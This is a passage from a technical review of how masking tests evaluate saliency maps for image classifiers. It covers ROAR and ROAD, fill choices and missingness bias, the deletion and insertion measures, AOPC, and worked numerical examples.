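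Similar problems arise in ROAR, a test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that removes the top-ranked inputs from all training and test images and retrains the network. The paper warns that when inputs duplicate each other, performance may not fall until all of them are removed. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses this in text classifiers by recomputing the importance scores after each round of removal and retraining. A faithful method should then rank the remaining duplicate as important, so that a later round removes it. The paper notes that some duplicates might still remain unless each round removes only one token (a word or part of a word), which would require too much retraining.

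A masking test needs no retraining, so recomputing a gradient map adds only a backward pass per step, though each new RISE map requires many more runs through the network. The main objection to recomputation is that it changes what the experiment evaluates. People usually look at the map of the intact image, but the recomputed test evaluates a series of maps, most of them for partly masked images. Recomputation also requires access to the saliency method, whereas a test with a fixed map can evaluate any array of scores, even one drawn by hand.

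### Whether the regions are needed and whether they suffice

Masking the most important regions first tests whether the network's prediction depends on them. Masking the least important regions first leaves the top-ranked ones until last, so it tests whether those regions are enough for the prediction. This second order is equivalent to an insertion test run in reverse, since uncovering the top $k$ regions of a fully masked image gives the same picture as masking all the others.

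In the example of the two goldfish, we can divide the photograph into eight regions, with each fish in its own region, and assume the score is 10 while at least one fish is visible and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over the eight masking steps, and higher is better in both columns.

| Ranking | Average fall, most important first | Average score, least important first |
|---|---|---|
| both fish at the top | 8.75 | 8.75 |
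| left fish first, right fish last | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| random | 3.75 | 6.25 |

The map that ranks the right fish last does worse than random in the first column, because the right fish stays visible until the final step. In the second column, the same map gets the best possible result, because the left fish alone keeps the score at 10.

The opposite can happen when the network needs two parts together. Suppose it recognises a single fish only if both the head and the tail are visible, and a map ranks the head first and the tail last. The score falls to 0 at the first step in either order, which is the best possible result for most-important-first masking and the worst for least-important-first masking.

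*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) asks whether a map should capture all the information that supports the class or only a minimal set. If the aim is a minimal set, marking one fish is correct. Qin and colleagues make a similar point with a picture of a ship. If the top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image, masking the most important pixels first has little effect, because the remaining pixels still show most of the ship. Masking the least important pixels first favours this map, because the scattered pixels preserve a little of every part of the image. A map whose top-ranked pixels cover the whole ship does better in the first order and worse in the second. They therefore consider some disagreement between the orders unavoidable.

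*Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) recommends testing both removal and retention, because removal alone may not expose errors in how a map ranks the most informative regions. The test must also mask enough of the image. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, to keep the images close to those the network was trained on. In least-important-first order, this tests only whether the network's output depends on the lowest-ranked 15%. It doesn't show that the top regions are sufficient, because at least 85% of the image is still visible.

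### What should settle a disagreement

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They use two measures from research on text: sufficiency, the fall in score when only the selected features remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, the fall when those features are removed (higher is better).

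Their example has four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Each explanation selects two of them.

| Features selected | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 14 |

Features 2 and 3 do best on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 do best on comprehensiveness. The explanation in the last row ranks features by scores that exactly predict the effect of removing each one alone (12, 3, 2 and 1), yet its top two features do worst on both measures. Adding a feature never lowers the class score in this example, so the reversal doesn't depend on features that count against the class. Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to prove that such reversals are possible, so the example doesn't show how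 common they are with real networks and photographs.

They argue that better measurement won't remove this kind of disagreement. An explanation that lists two features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and one of these can be true while the other is false. Faithfulness requires the explanation to be accurate but doesn't determine which meaning is intended. The choice of measure should therefore depend on what people use the explanation to assert, what purpose it serves, and any rules about what it must disclose. They classify AOPC as a test of whether the score depends on the marked features, and insertion as a test of whether those features support a high score.

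It is sensible to choose a masking order that suits the purpose of the test. To test whether a network relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, one should mask the label and see whether the score falls. Someone who wants a small crop that preserves the network's answer should instead keep only the top regions.

The intended use may still not settle every choice. Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally assigns 2 to each, so a notice that lists only the top two reasons omits both. Yet correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything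 the notice lists. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, just as hiding one goldfish changes nothing. The paper leaves open how to treat such combinations.

Qin and colleagues offer a more cautious rule for cases where the intended use doesn't settle the choice. They fix the number and size of the selected regions, then measure the network's accuracy on images reconstructed from those regions and on images reconstructed from the rest. One method beats another only if its selected regions give at least as high an accuracy and the rest give at most as high an accuracy, without using more or larger regions. If neither method beats the other, the two are incomparable. By the same logic, the explanation with features 1 and 2 in the last table loses to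 both of the others, and neither of those beats the other.

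## Choosing what replaces a masked region

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of numbers, so a tester has to fill the masked region with something. The score may then fall because the network has lost information or because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data (out-of-distribution). This ambiguity made Sundararajan and colleagues distrust masking tests.

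An experiment in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* suggests how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels held enough information to classify most images correctly, but the original network could use almost none of it. Part of the gap may come from the new networks learning cues that the original didn't use, but this seems unlikely to explain all 63 percentage points.

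### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues call the errors that a fill introduces missingness bias. They blacked out random 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph dotted with black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was partly classifying the mask. With a quarter of the image covered, most of its new predictions were unrelated to the original ones.

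The choice of replacement can ruin a masking test. Jain and colleagues ranked image patches with LIME, a saliency method that switches regions on and off and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. They then masked the top-ranked patches in a ResNet-50's input images, using four rankings: one from the network's own LIME map, one from a ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, one from a transformer, and one random. All four changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a LIME map from a random ranking.

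A transformer treats each patch as a separate item, so the researchers could delete patches from its input instead of painting them black. Convolutional networks have no equivalent of this deletion. When patches were deleted, the transformer's own saliency map did best, and deleting patches in random order changed few predictions.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures the bias as the shift in a network's overall class distribution under random masking, and corrects it by recalibrating the output probabilities. This takes little compute because it needs only those probabilities. It might stop the network from predicting "crossword puzzle" too often, but it can't recover evidence that no longer affects the output.

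### What each fill removes and adds

| Fill | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| black | all colour and texture in the region | sharp edges and dark shapes |
| dataset mean | all colour and texture in the region | a flat patch, usually with weaker edges than black |
| noise | all colour and texture in the region | fine texture and strong local contrasts |
| blur | fine detail, and larger shapes if the blur is strong | smooth areas that rarely occur in sharp photographs |
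| inpainting | whatever the computed guess doesn't restore | new objects or scenery |

Programmers often rescale an image's colours before it enters a network, so setting masked pixels to zero may turn them mid-grey or the dataset's mean colour rather than black.

Anyone who masks a region by blurring it has to choose how strong the blur should be. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, point out that a light blur creates almost no artefacts but removes almost no information, while a very strong one turns the image into a single colour. They blurred whole ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts, required that a ResNet-50's accuracy drop to zero, and on that basis chose a Gaussian filter with a radius of 14.

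Inpainting produces an image that resembles a real photograph, but it can fail as a test because the program may restore the evidence that was masked. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, illustrate this with the well-known example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first. When the tester masks the snow, the inpainting program paints more snow to match the dog and the landscape around it, and the score hardly changes. If the tester masks the dog, the program may replace it with snow as well, which adds evidence for "husky". In another of their examples, one map selected scattered pixels and a second selected a more structured set. The program reconstructed much the same picture from both, so both maps got the same result.

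Plain fills can also carry evidence for a class. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images made entirely of one fill, and for some fills it predicted a class with high confidence. If a masking curve ends on such an image, the input still contains evidence for a class when everything has been masked.

### How the fill changes the ranking of methods

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured the deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the logit as regions are masked, starting with the most important. A lower score is better. They tried eleven fills for the masked regions, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the fill that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing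 the fill.

The insertion score gave much steadier rankings across 14,000 maps. To find out why, the researchers estimated how unfamiliar each partly masked image was to the network by measuring the distance between its activations and those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were mostly close to it.

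One explanation for why insertion ranks saliency maps more consistently across fills than deletion does is its starting point. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so it gives high scores to maps that need only a few steps to restore an image like those the network was trained on. Much the same maps do this whatever the fill. If this is right, the steady ranking is not evidence that the test measures faithfulness.

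The explanation is plausible, but the 80% figure doesn't prove it. The figure describes where the area under the curves accumulates, but the curves of different methods may separate elsewhere. A deletion curve is highest at the start, when the image is nearly intact, so much of its area will come from familiar-looking images even if the saliency map is poor.

The pattern also weakened on a vision transformer. With nine fills and 6,000 maps, deletion was as unstable as before and insertion became slightly unstable too. The rankings also depended on the fill when the deletion score was subtracted from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a more consistent measure.

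### Why this happens even in a linear model

Picard and colleagues show that the problem doesn't depend on anything peculiar to deep networks. Take a linear function of $d$ pixels:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

If the fill is zero, masking pixel $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Suppose the tester masks the pixels in the order $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$ and adds up the scores after every step. The loss from the first pixel counts in all $d$ steps, the loss from the second in $d-1$, and so on:

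$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\, w_{u_j} x_{u_j}$$

Masking the pixels with the largest $w_i x_i$ first minimizes the total. Input×Gradient ranks pixels by this product. Integrated Gradients with a black reference, occlusion and RISE give the same ranking in this linear case, so all four methods are optimal.

For noise, Picard and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to each masked pixel and conclude that the plain gradient, $w_i$, becomes optimal. Their proof has a sign error. The noise averages ½, so adding it to pixel $i$ changes the expected output by $+\tfrac12 w_i$, and the expected total is

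$$d\,f(x) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\, w_{u_j}$$

This is smallest when the tester masks the pixels with the lowest $w_i$ first, which is the reverse of the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking would be optimal if the tester subtracted the noise.

In the experiments, the noise fill replaces the pixel, so the expected fall in output is $w_i(x_i - \tfrac12)$ and the best map is Input×Gradient measured from mid-grey. In general, for a fill with average value $c_i$, the best map is $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, which Integrated Gradients computes with $c$ as its reference image.

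An example with two pixels shows the effect. Pixel A has a value of 1 and a weight of 1, and pixel B has a value of 0.6 and a weight of 3.

| What happens to a masked pixel | Expected fall from A | Expected fall from B | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero replaces it | 1.0 | 1.8 | B |
| noise replaces it | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| noise is added to it | −0.5 | −1.5 | A |
| noise is subtracted from it | 0.5 | 1.5 | B |

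The main claim still holds after the correction. Even for a linear model, the best saliency map depends on the fill, and a method has an advantage when its reference image matches the fill. The same orders are also optimal for insertion, so there is no theoretical reason to expect insertion to be more stable.

### A fill made for one network

A network may have learned something about black areas, even though they look empty to a person. Picard and colleagues therefore compute the fill using the network under test. They start with an image whose spatial frequencies have the dataset's average strengths, which makes it look somewhat natural. An optimiser then shifts the phases of those frequencies (roughly, where the light and dark parts fall) to bring the activations just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. If those activations were exactly zero, the logits would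 depend only on the last layer's fixed biases.

The researchers judged fills by how far they lowered the logits and how close the filled images stayed to the training data. The existing fills that did well on one measure did badly on the other, while the computed fill offered a better compromise.

The fill was also designed to do well on both measures. Zero activations almost guarantee low logits, and the fill's distance from the training data is then the length of the smallest activation vector of any training image. That distance is small only if some training image barely activates the network. The near-guarantee of low logits also applies only to an image made entirely of fill. A photograph with a few patches of fill has seams and may behave quite differently.

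Picard and colleagues report no ranking of saliency methods with the new fill, so their results don't show whether it makes deletion rankings more stable or more accurate. They also acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. The fills for nine networks looked very different from each other, so anyone comparing networks has to choose between a different fill for each and a common fill that may not be neutral for all of them.

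### Retraining on masked images

ROAR (remove and retrain) approaches the problem from the other side, by making masked images familiar to the network.

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in every image with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
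4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A good map should make the accuracy fall steeply. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that drops negative signals during the backward pass) did worse than a random order on three datasets. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares SmoothGrad's gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

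The cost is enormous. The study made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 training runs.

Retraining also raises a problem in principle, because the network being tested is not the one that produced the maps. The paper shows why this matters using artificial data with 16 features, four of which carry the signal, and a ranking that puts the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking. With retraining, it held up until 75% of the features were gone. The paper concludes that ROAR exposes a bad ranking that looks good under the ordinary test.

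But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model gives weight to the twelve signal-free features to cancel it, so the original model did use them. ROAR measured what a new model could still learn from the data, while the ordinary test came closer to measuring what the original model relied on. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, suspect that a similar mismatch explains why well-known methods did worse than random under ROAR.

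ROAR also depends heavily on the shape of the masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, masked half of each photograph in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle, although neither mask depended on a network. They then blurred real saliency maps before the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

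Some of these improvements may still be real, since averaging neighbouring scores reduces noise and may make a blurred map rank areas better than the original did. The random rectangle is the more damaging result because it contained no information for blurring to clarify.

### When the mask reveals the class

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so masking leaves a hole on the same side. A network retrained on such pictures can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores very poorly on ROAR. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example to introduce what they call class information leakage.

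CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained only on the masks, as black-and-white patterns with no pixel values from the photographs, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Since each saliency map explains the original network's prediction, the mask may reveal that prediction as well as the object's outline.

Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, makes the problem precise. For the masked image $x'$, the mask $M$ and the class $C$:

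$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The last is the extra information the mask would give someone who already has the masked image. If the fill is a single colour, anyone can work out the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In practice, a network with three convolutional layers could identify the filled-in pixels with almost no errors.

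### Interpolating from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that is hard to detect. They call it noisy linear imputation, and the test that uses it is ROAD (remove and debias). Each missing pixel has to equal a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

Each missing pixel is set to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours counting twice as much as the four diagonal ones. Some of those neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that follow the formula exactly.

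The researchers ranked eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings from different versions of the test. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| most- and least-important-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| most- and least-important-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
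| with and without retraining, most-important-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| with and without retraining, least-important-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the fill was less conspicuous. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD is the most practical of the remedies, since it works on the original network and takes little more computation than filling with a plain colour.

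Agreement between tests doesn't show that they are right. All eight methods were versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, and Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. The images were also tiny. In the middle of a large covered square, the nearest known pixels are far away, so the interpolation produces a smooth blend of the colours around the edge, much like a strong blur.

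### Training once with random masks

Brocki and Chung (2023) also retrain the network, but only once. Their procedure, feature perturbation augmentation, includes randomly masked images in the training data.

1. Select each small batch of training images for masking with a probability of 50%.
2. Draw a masking rate for the batch, up to 30% for ImageNet, and set each pixel to zero with that probability.
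3. At each pixel position, with a probability of 1%, also set a square to zero, with sides of up to 10 pixels.
4. Train the network as usual, then compute the maps and run the masking test on this same network.

Every saliency method is tested on the same network, and that network's training uses no saliency maps, so the training masks can't favour a method or reveal a class. Hesse and colleagues follow a related idea when they fine-tune networks for their in-domain single-deletion score. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet (from 76.2% to 74.7%), 2 points on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

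Brocki and Chung scored each map by the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves. A higher score is better, and a random order scores zero. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on Food-101.

| Map | Ordinary training | With random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
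| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Signed Integrated Gradients had scored well below squared SmoothGrad but now scored more than twice as high. In the least-important-first test, the logit now rose at the start, as it should when the tester removes evidence against the class. In the ordinary network it had fallen immediately, which Brocki and Chung attribute to artefacts that hid the effect of removing pixels with negative attributions.

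Training with random rectangles alone didn't have the same effect, so the masks in training probably need to resemble those in the test. The new top-ranked methods also fit the linear case. Masking set the pixels to zero, and Input×Gradient estimates the effect of that change, so it might do worse with a different fill. The method evaluates maps of a specially trained network, so someone who wants to check the maps of a network already in use can't assume that the results carry over.

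### Estimating how much of a fall is artefact

In their 2022 paper, Brocki and Chung accept that masking causes artefacts and try to put an upper limit on them. They mask a growing share of each image by blurring it and plot the network's accuracy. $F$ is the area above the accuracy curve in most-important-first order, and $U$ is the same area in least-important-first order. Each is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts:

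$$F = F_I + F_A \qquad U = U_I + U_A$$

The tester can measure only $F$ and $U$. To separate the parts, Brocki and Chung repeat the test with the wrong masks. Each image gets the mask of another, randomly chosen image, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in both directions, because objects in ImageNet tend to be in the middle. These masks know nothing about the image, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. The difference between the two areas, $F^s - U^s$, should then come from artefacts alone:

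$$F^s - U^s \approx F_A - U_A$$

The artefacts in the least-important-first test can't exceed its whole loss, so $U_A \le U$. Substituting this gives the limit:

$$F_A \le \delta = U + F^s - U^s$$

The information part of the result then lies between $F - \delta$ and $F$. In the final calculation they took both $U$ and $U^s$ from squared SmoothGrad, which had the lowest least-important-first loss, and counted a negative difference as zero. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with up to 40% of the pixels blurred, the results (multiplied by 100) were:

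| Map | $F$ | Limit on artefacts | Range for lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

Artefacts account for at most 13% of the result for the gradient and up to 37% for the random order. The ranges for the two SmoothGrad methods overlap, so the test can't rank one above the other. Both beat Integrated Gradients, which beats the gradient.

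The weakest assumption is that both orders of a wrong mask remove equal amounts of information. Song and colleagues used rectangles to show that regions of the same area can hold very different amounts depending on their shape. If the top-ranked pixels are more clumped than the bottom-ranked ones, $F^s$ includes extra lost information and the limit comes out too high, which is the safer error. The limit comes out too low if they are less clumped. The method also assumes that the effects of artefacts and lost information add up. An odd-looking patch might do little harm while the object is in full view but change the prediction once half the object is masked.

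Brocki and Chung's results look much more encouraging than those of Jain and colleagues, who couldn't distinguish real maps from random ones on the same architecture. But the two studies used different maps and regions, and Brocki and Chung blurred the masked pixels while Jain and colleagues made them black. Brocki and Chung's low percentages therefore apply to blurred pixels and shouldn't be used to defend a test with black squares.

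### Signs that the fill is driving a result

The quickest way to check whether a fill is neutral is to run the network on an image that consists only of the fill. If the network confidently predicts a class, the fill isn't neutral, and the lower end of every masking curve is suspect. It also helps to cover half of each image, for example, and count how often the network predicts each class. If masking makes it label hundreds of photographs in a balanced set as crossword puzzles, the fill is very likely biasing its predictions.

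A map should also beat a random masking order by a wide margin. But scattered random squares differ in shape from the regions most maps select, so shifted masks from other images are a stricter comparison. If these lower the score almost as much as the correct masks do, most of the drop comes from the fill and the shape of the holes. For tests with retraining, training a classifier only on the masks will show how much they reveal about the class.

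The most useful check is to repeat the test with another fill. The sizes of the drops will change, which is fine, but the order of the methods should stay the same. The two fills need to have different flaws. Black and the mean colour both leave flat patches with visible outlines, so getting the same ranking with both is only weak evidence for it. Blur or noisy linear imputation makes a better second fill. If Integrated Gradients with a black reference wins when the fill is also black, it's worth changing the reference or the fill before trusting the result. When two methods swap places between fills, the test hasn't shown that either is better, and readers can't see this in a paper that reports only one fill.

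## Turning score changes into a measure

A masking test produces a list of scores for each image and map. To compare maps, researchers reduce each list to one number, and their choice of formula, score and stopping point can change which map ranks highest.

Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.90 when all four are visible. The table gives the probability for each combination of masked regions.

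| Regions masked | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 |
| one | A 0.40, B 0.75, C 0.85, D 0.88 |
| two | AB 0.20, AC 0.35, AD 0.38, BC 0.65, BD 0.70, CD 0.80 |
| three | ABC 0.10, ABD 0.15, ACD 0.30, BCD 0.55 |
| all four | 0.05 |

Map 1 ranks the regions A, B, C, D from most to least important, and map 2 ranks them C, A, B, D. Map 2 therefore starts with a region that hardly matters on its own.

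### The masking curve and AOPC

With $f(x^{(k)})$ as the score after $k$ of $L$ masking steps, Samek and colleagues write AOPC for one image as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

They then average this over all images. For map 1 in most-important-first order, the scores are 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{0 + 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85}{5} = 0.570$$

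The other orders work the same way.

| Order | Regions in turn | Scores | Sum of falls | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| map 1, most important first | A, B, C, D | 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 2.85 | 0.570 |
| map 2, most important first | C, A, B, D | 0.90, 0.85, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.450 |
| map 1, least important first | D, C, B, A | 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.55, 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.264 |
| map 2, least important first | D, B, A, C | 0.90, 0.88, 0.70, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.364 |
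| random | all 24 orders | 0.90, 0.72, 0.513, 0.275, 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.408 |

A higher AOPC is better in most-important-first order and a lower one is better in least-important-first order. Map 1 wins both ways.

An AOPC of 0.570 is the highest that any order of these four regions can produce from a starting score of 0.90, and the lowest is 0.264. This range differs from image to image, so an AOPC is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The value also depends on the averaging convention, since dividing by the four masking steps instead of the five points would raise 0.570 to 0.7125.

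The random-order baseline is the average score over all orders. After one step it is (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.88) / 4 = 0.72, and the later points are averages over the pairs and triples of regions. Map 1 beats the baseline by 0.162 and map 2 by 0.042, so masking in a random order would, on average, give most of map 2's 0.450. Real images have too many orders to try them all. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, drew 100 random orders of pixels for each image and averaged the results.

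### Deletion, insertion and the gap

Many papers report the area under the masking curve instead of the area over it. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps and straight lines join the points, the area is

$$\frac{1}{L}\left[\frac{f(x^{(0)}) + f(x^{(L)})}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

The area under the most-important-first curve is the deletion area. For map 1, it is (0.475 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.2938. An insertion test traces the least-important-first curve backwards, so the area under that curve is the insertion area if the test masks the whole image and both tests use the same fill. For map 1, it is (0.475 + 0.88 + 0.80 + 0.55) / 4 = 0.6763.

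| Measure | Better | Map 1 | Map 2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | higher | 0.570 | 0.450 | 0.408 |
| AOPC, least important first | lower | 0.264 | 0.364 | 0.408 |
| gap between the two AOPCs | higher | 0.306 | 0.086 | 0 |
| deletion area | lower | 0.2938 | 0.4438 | 0.4958 |
| insertion area | higher | 0.6763 | 0.5513 | 0.4958 |
| insertion minus deletion | higher | 0.3825 | 0.1075 | 0 |

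The two gaps contain the same information, so reporting both doesn't confirm a result twice. The curves share their first and last points, which cancel, so the gaps differ only because one formula divides by five and the other by four (0.306 × 5/4 = 0.3825). This relationship fails if deletion and insertion use different fills. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023), for example, uses black patches for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

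A random order has an expected gap of zero, but a map with the same gap may still be better than random. Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, tested a ResNet-50 that detects whether a lung scan was made with a contrast agent. Integrated Gradients had a gap of 0.0 with signed scores, the same as the random order, and 0.42 with absolute values. The two separate curves, unlike the gap, show that accuracy fell quickly in both orders with the signed map, because the pixels with negative scores also mattered to the correct answer.

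Readers also need to check whether a lower or higher score is better, because the same name can refer to opposite tests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses "deletion" both for a test that masks the top-ranked pixels first, where lower is better, and for one that masks the least relevant pixels first, where higher is better.

None of these areas can compare maps if the test restores each region before masking the next, because, as Gomez and Mouchère point out, the area then no longer depends on the map. In the example, the four single-region scores average 0.72 whatever their order. Researchers can instead correlate each region's saliency score with the fall in score that masking it causes. If the saliency scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in map 1's order, the correlation is 0.90. In map 2's order, it is 0.26.

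### Which score to track

The true-class logit is suitable for testing whether masking removes evidence for the class, and the probability for tests where competition between classes matters.

Probabilities compress changes in logits near 0 as well as near 1. In a two-class network, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 means the true class's logit drops by 0.46 relative to the other class's, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 means a relative drop of 0.75. Near the middle, a fall from 0.525 to 0.475 requires a relative drop of only 0.20. Averaging probabilities treats all three as the same drop of 0.05.

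This compression may have affected one of Tomsett and colleagues' results. Their network classified 59% of the test images with a probability above 0.99. Two methods with signed scores did worse than random in least-important-first order, which removes evidence against the class first. The same methods did better than random on the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less. A score of 0.99 has almost no room to rise when evidence against the class is removed, but Tomsett and colleagues did not repeat the test with logits.

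Accuracy records only whether the network's answer is still correct. If the four-region image comes from a two-class task, the answer is correct while the probability of the correct class stays above 0.5. The answer becomes wrong after one region is masked using map 1 and after two using map 2, which gives AOPCs of 0.8 and 0.6. One image gives a very coarse result, so accuracy needs a large sample. It suits tests of whether masking changes the network's decisions. Rescaling all the logits doesn't change it, which helps when networks differ in calibration.

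Dividing each score by its starting value stops images with high starting scores from dominating the average. For example, a second image might start at a score of 0.30, with an AOPC of 0.05 for map 1 and 0.15 for map 2.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first image, starts at 0.90 | 0.570 | 0.450 |
| second image, starts at 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| plain average | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| average after dividing by the starting score | 0.400 | 0.500 |

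Map 1 does better on the plain average, but map 2 does better after each change is divided by the image's starting score. Dividing makes sense if every image should count equally and no starting score is near zero.

Division has another drawback when the scores are logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but a fall from 10 to 5 becomes a fall from 20 to 15, so the ratio of the final value to the starting value rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The difference is 5 in both cases. Brocki and Chung divide logits by their starting values when they compare training procedures, so their curves could differ partly because of a shift in the logits' zero point.

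The choice of scale can change which method scores higher when the methods are close. Kapishnikov and colleagues started with blurred images, restored the highest-ranked regions first and scored the results in two ways. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM led XRAI by 0.760 to 0.749 when they used the probability divided by its starting value, but XRAI led by 0.728 to 0.727 when they used accuracy. These differences are so small that it makes more sense to treat the methods as tied than to try to explain the reversal.

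### What the horizontal axis measures

The formulas above assume equal steps. If region A covers 70% of the image and the others 10% each, and the axis shows the fraction of the image masked, map 1's deletion area becomes 0.5075 and map 2's becomes 0.5375. Map 1's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, although no score has changed, because its first step now spans most of the axis.

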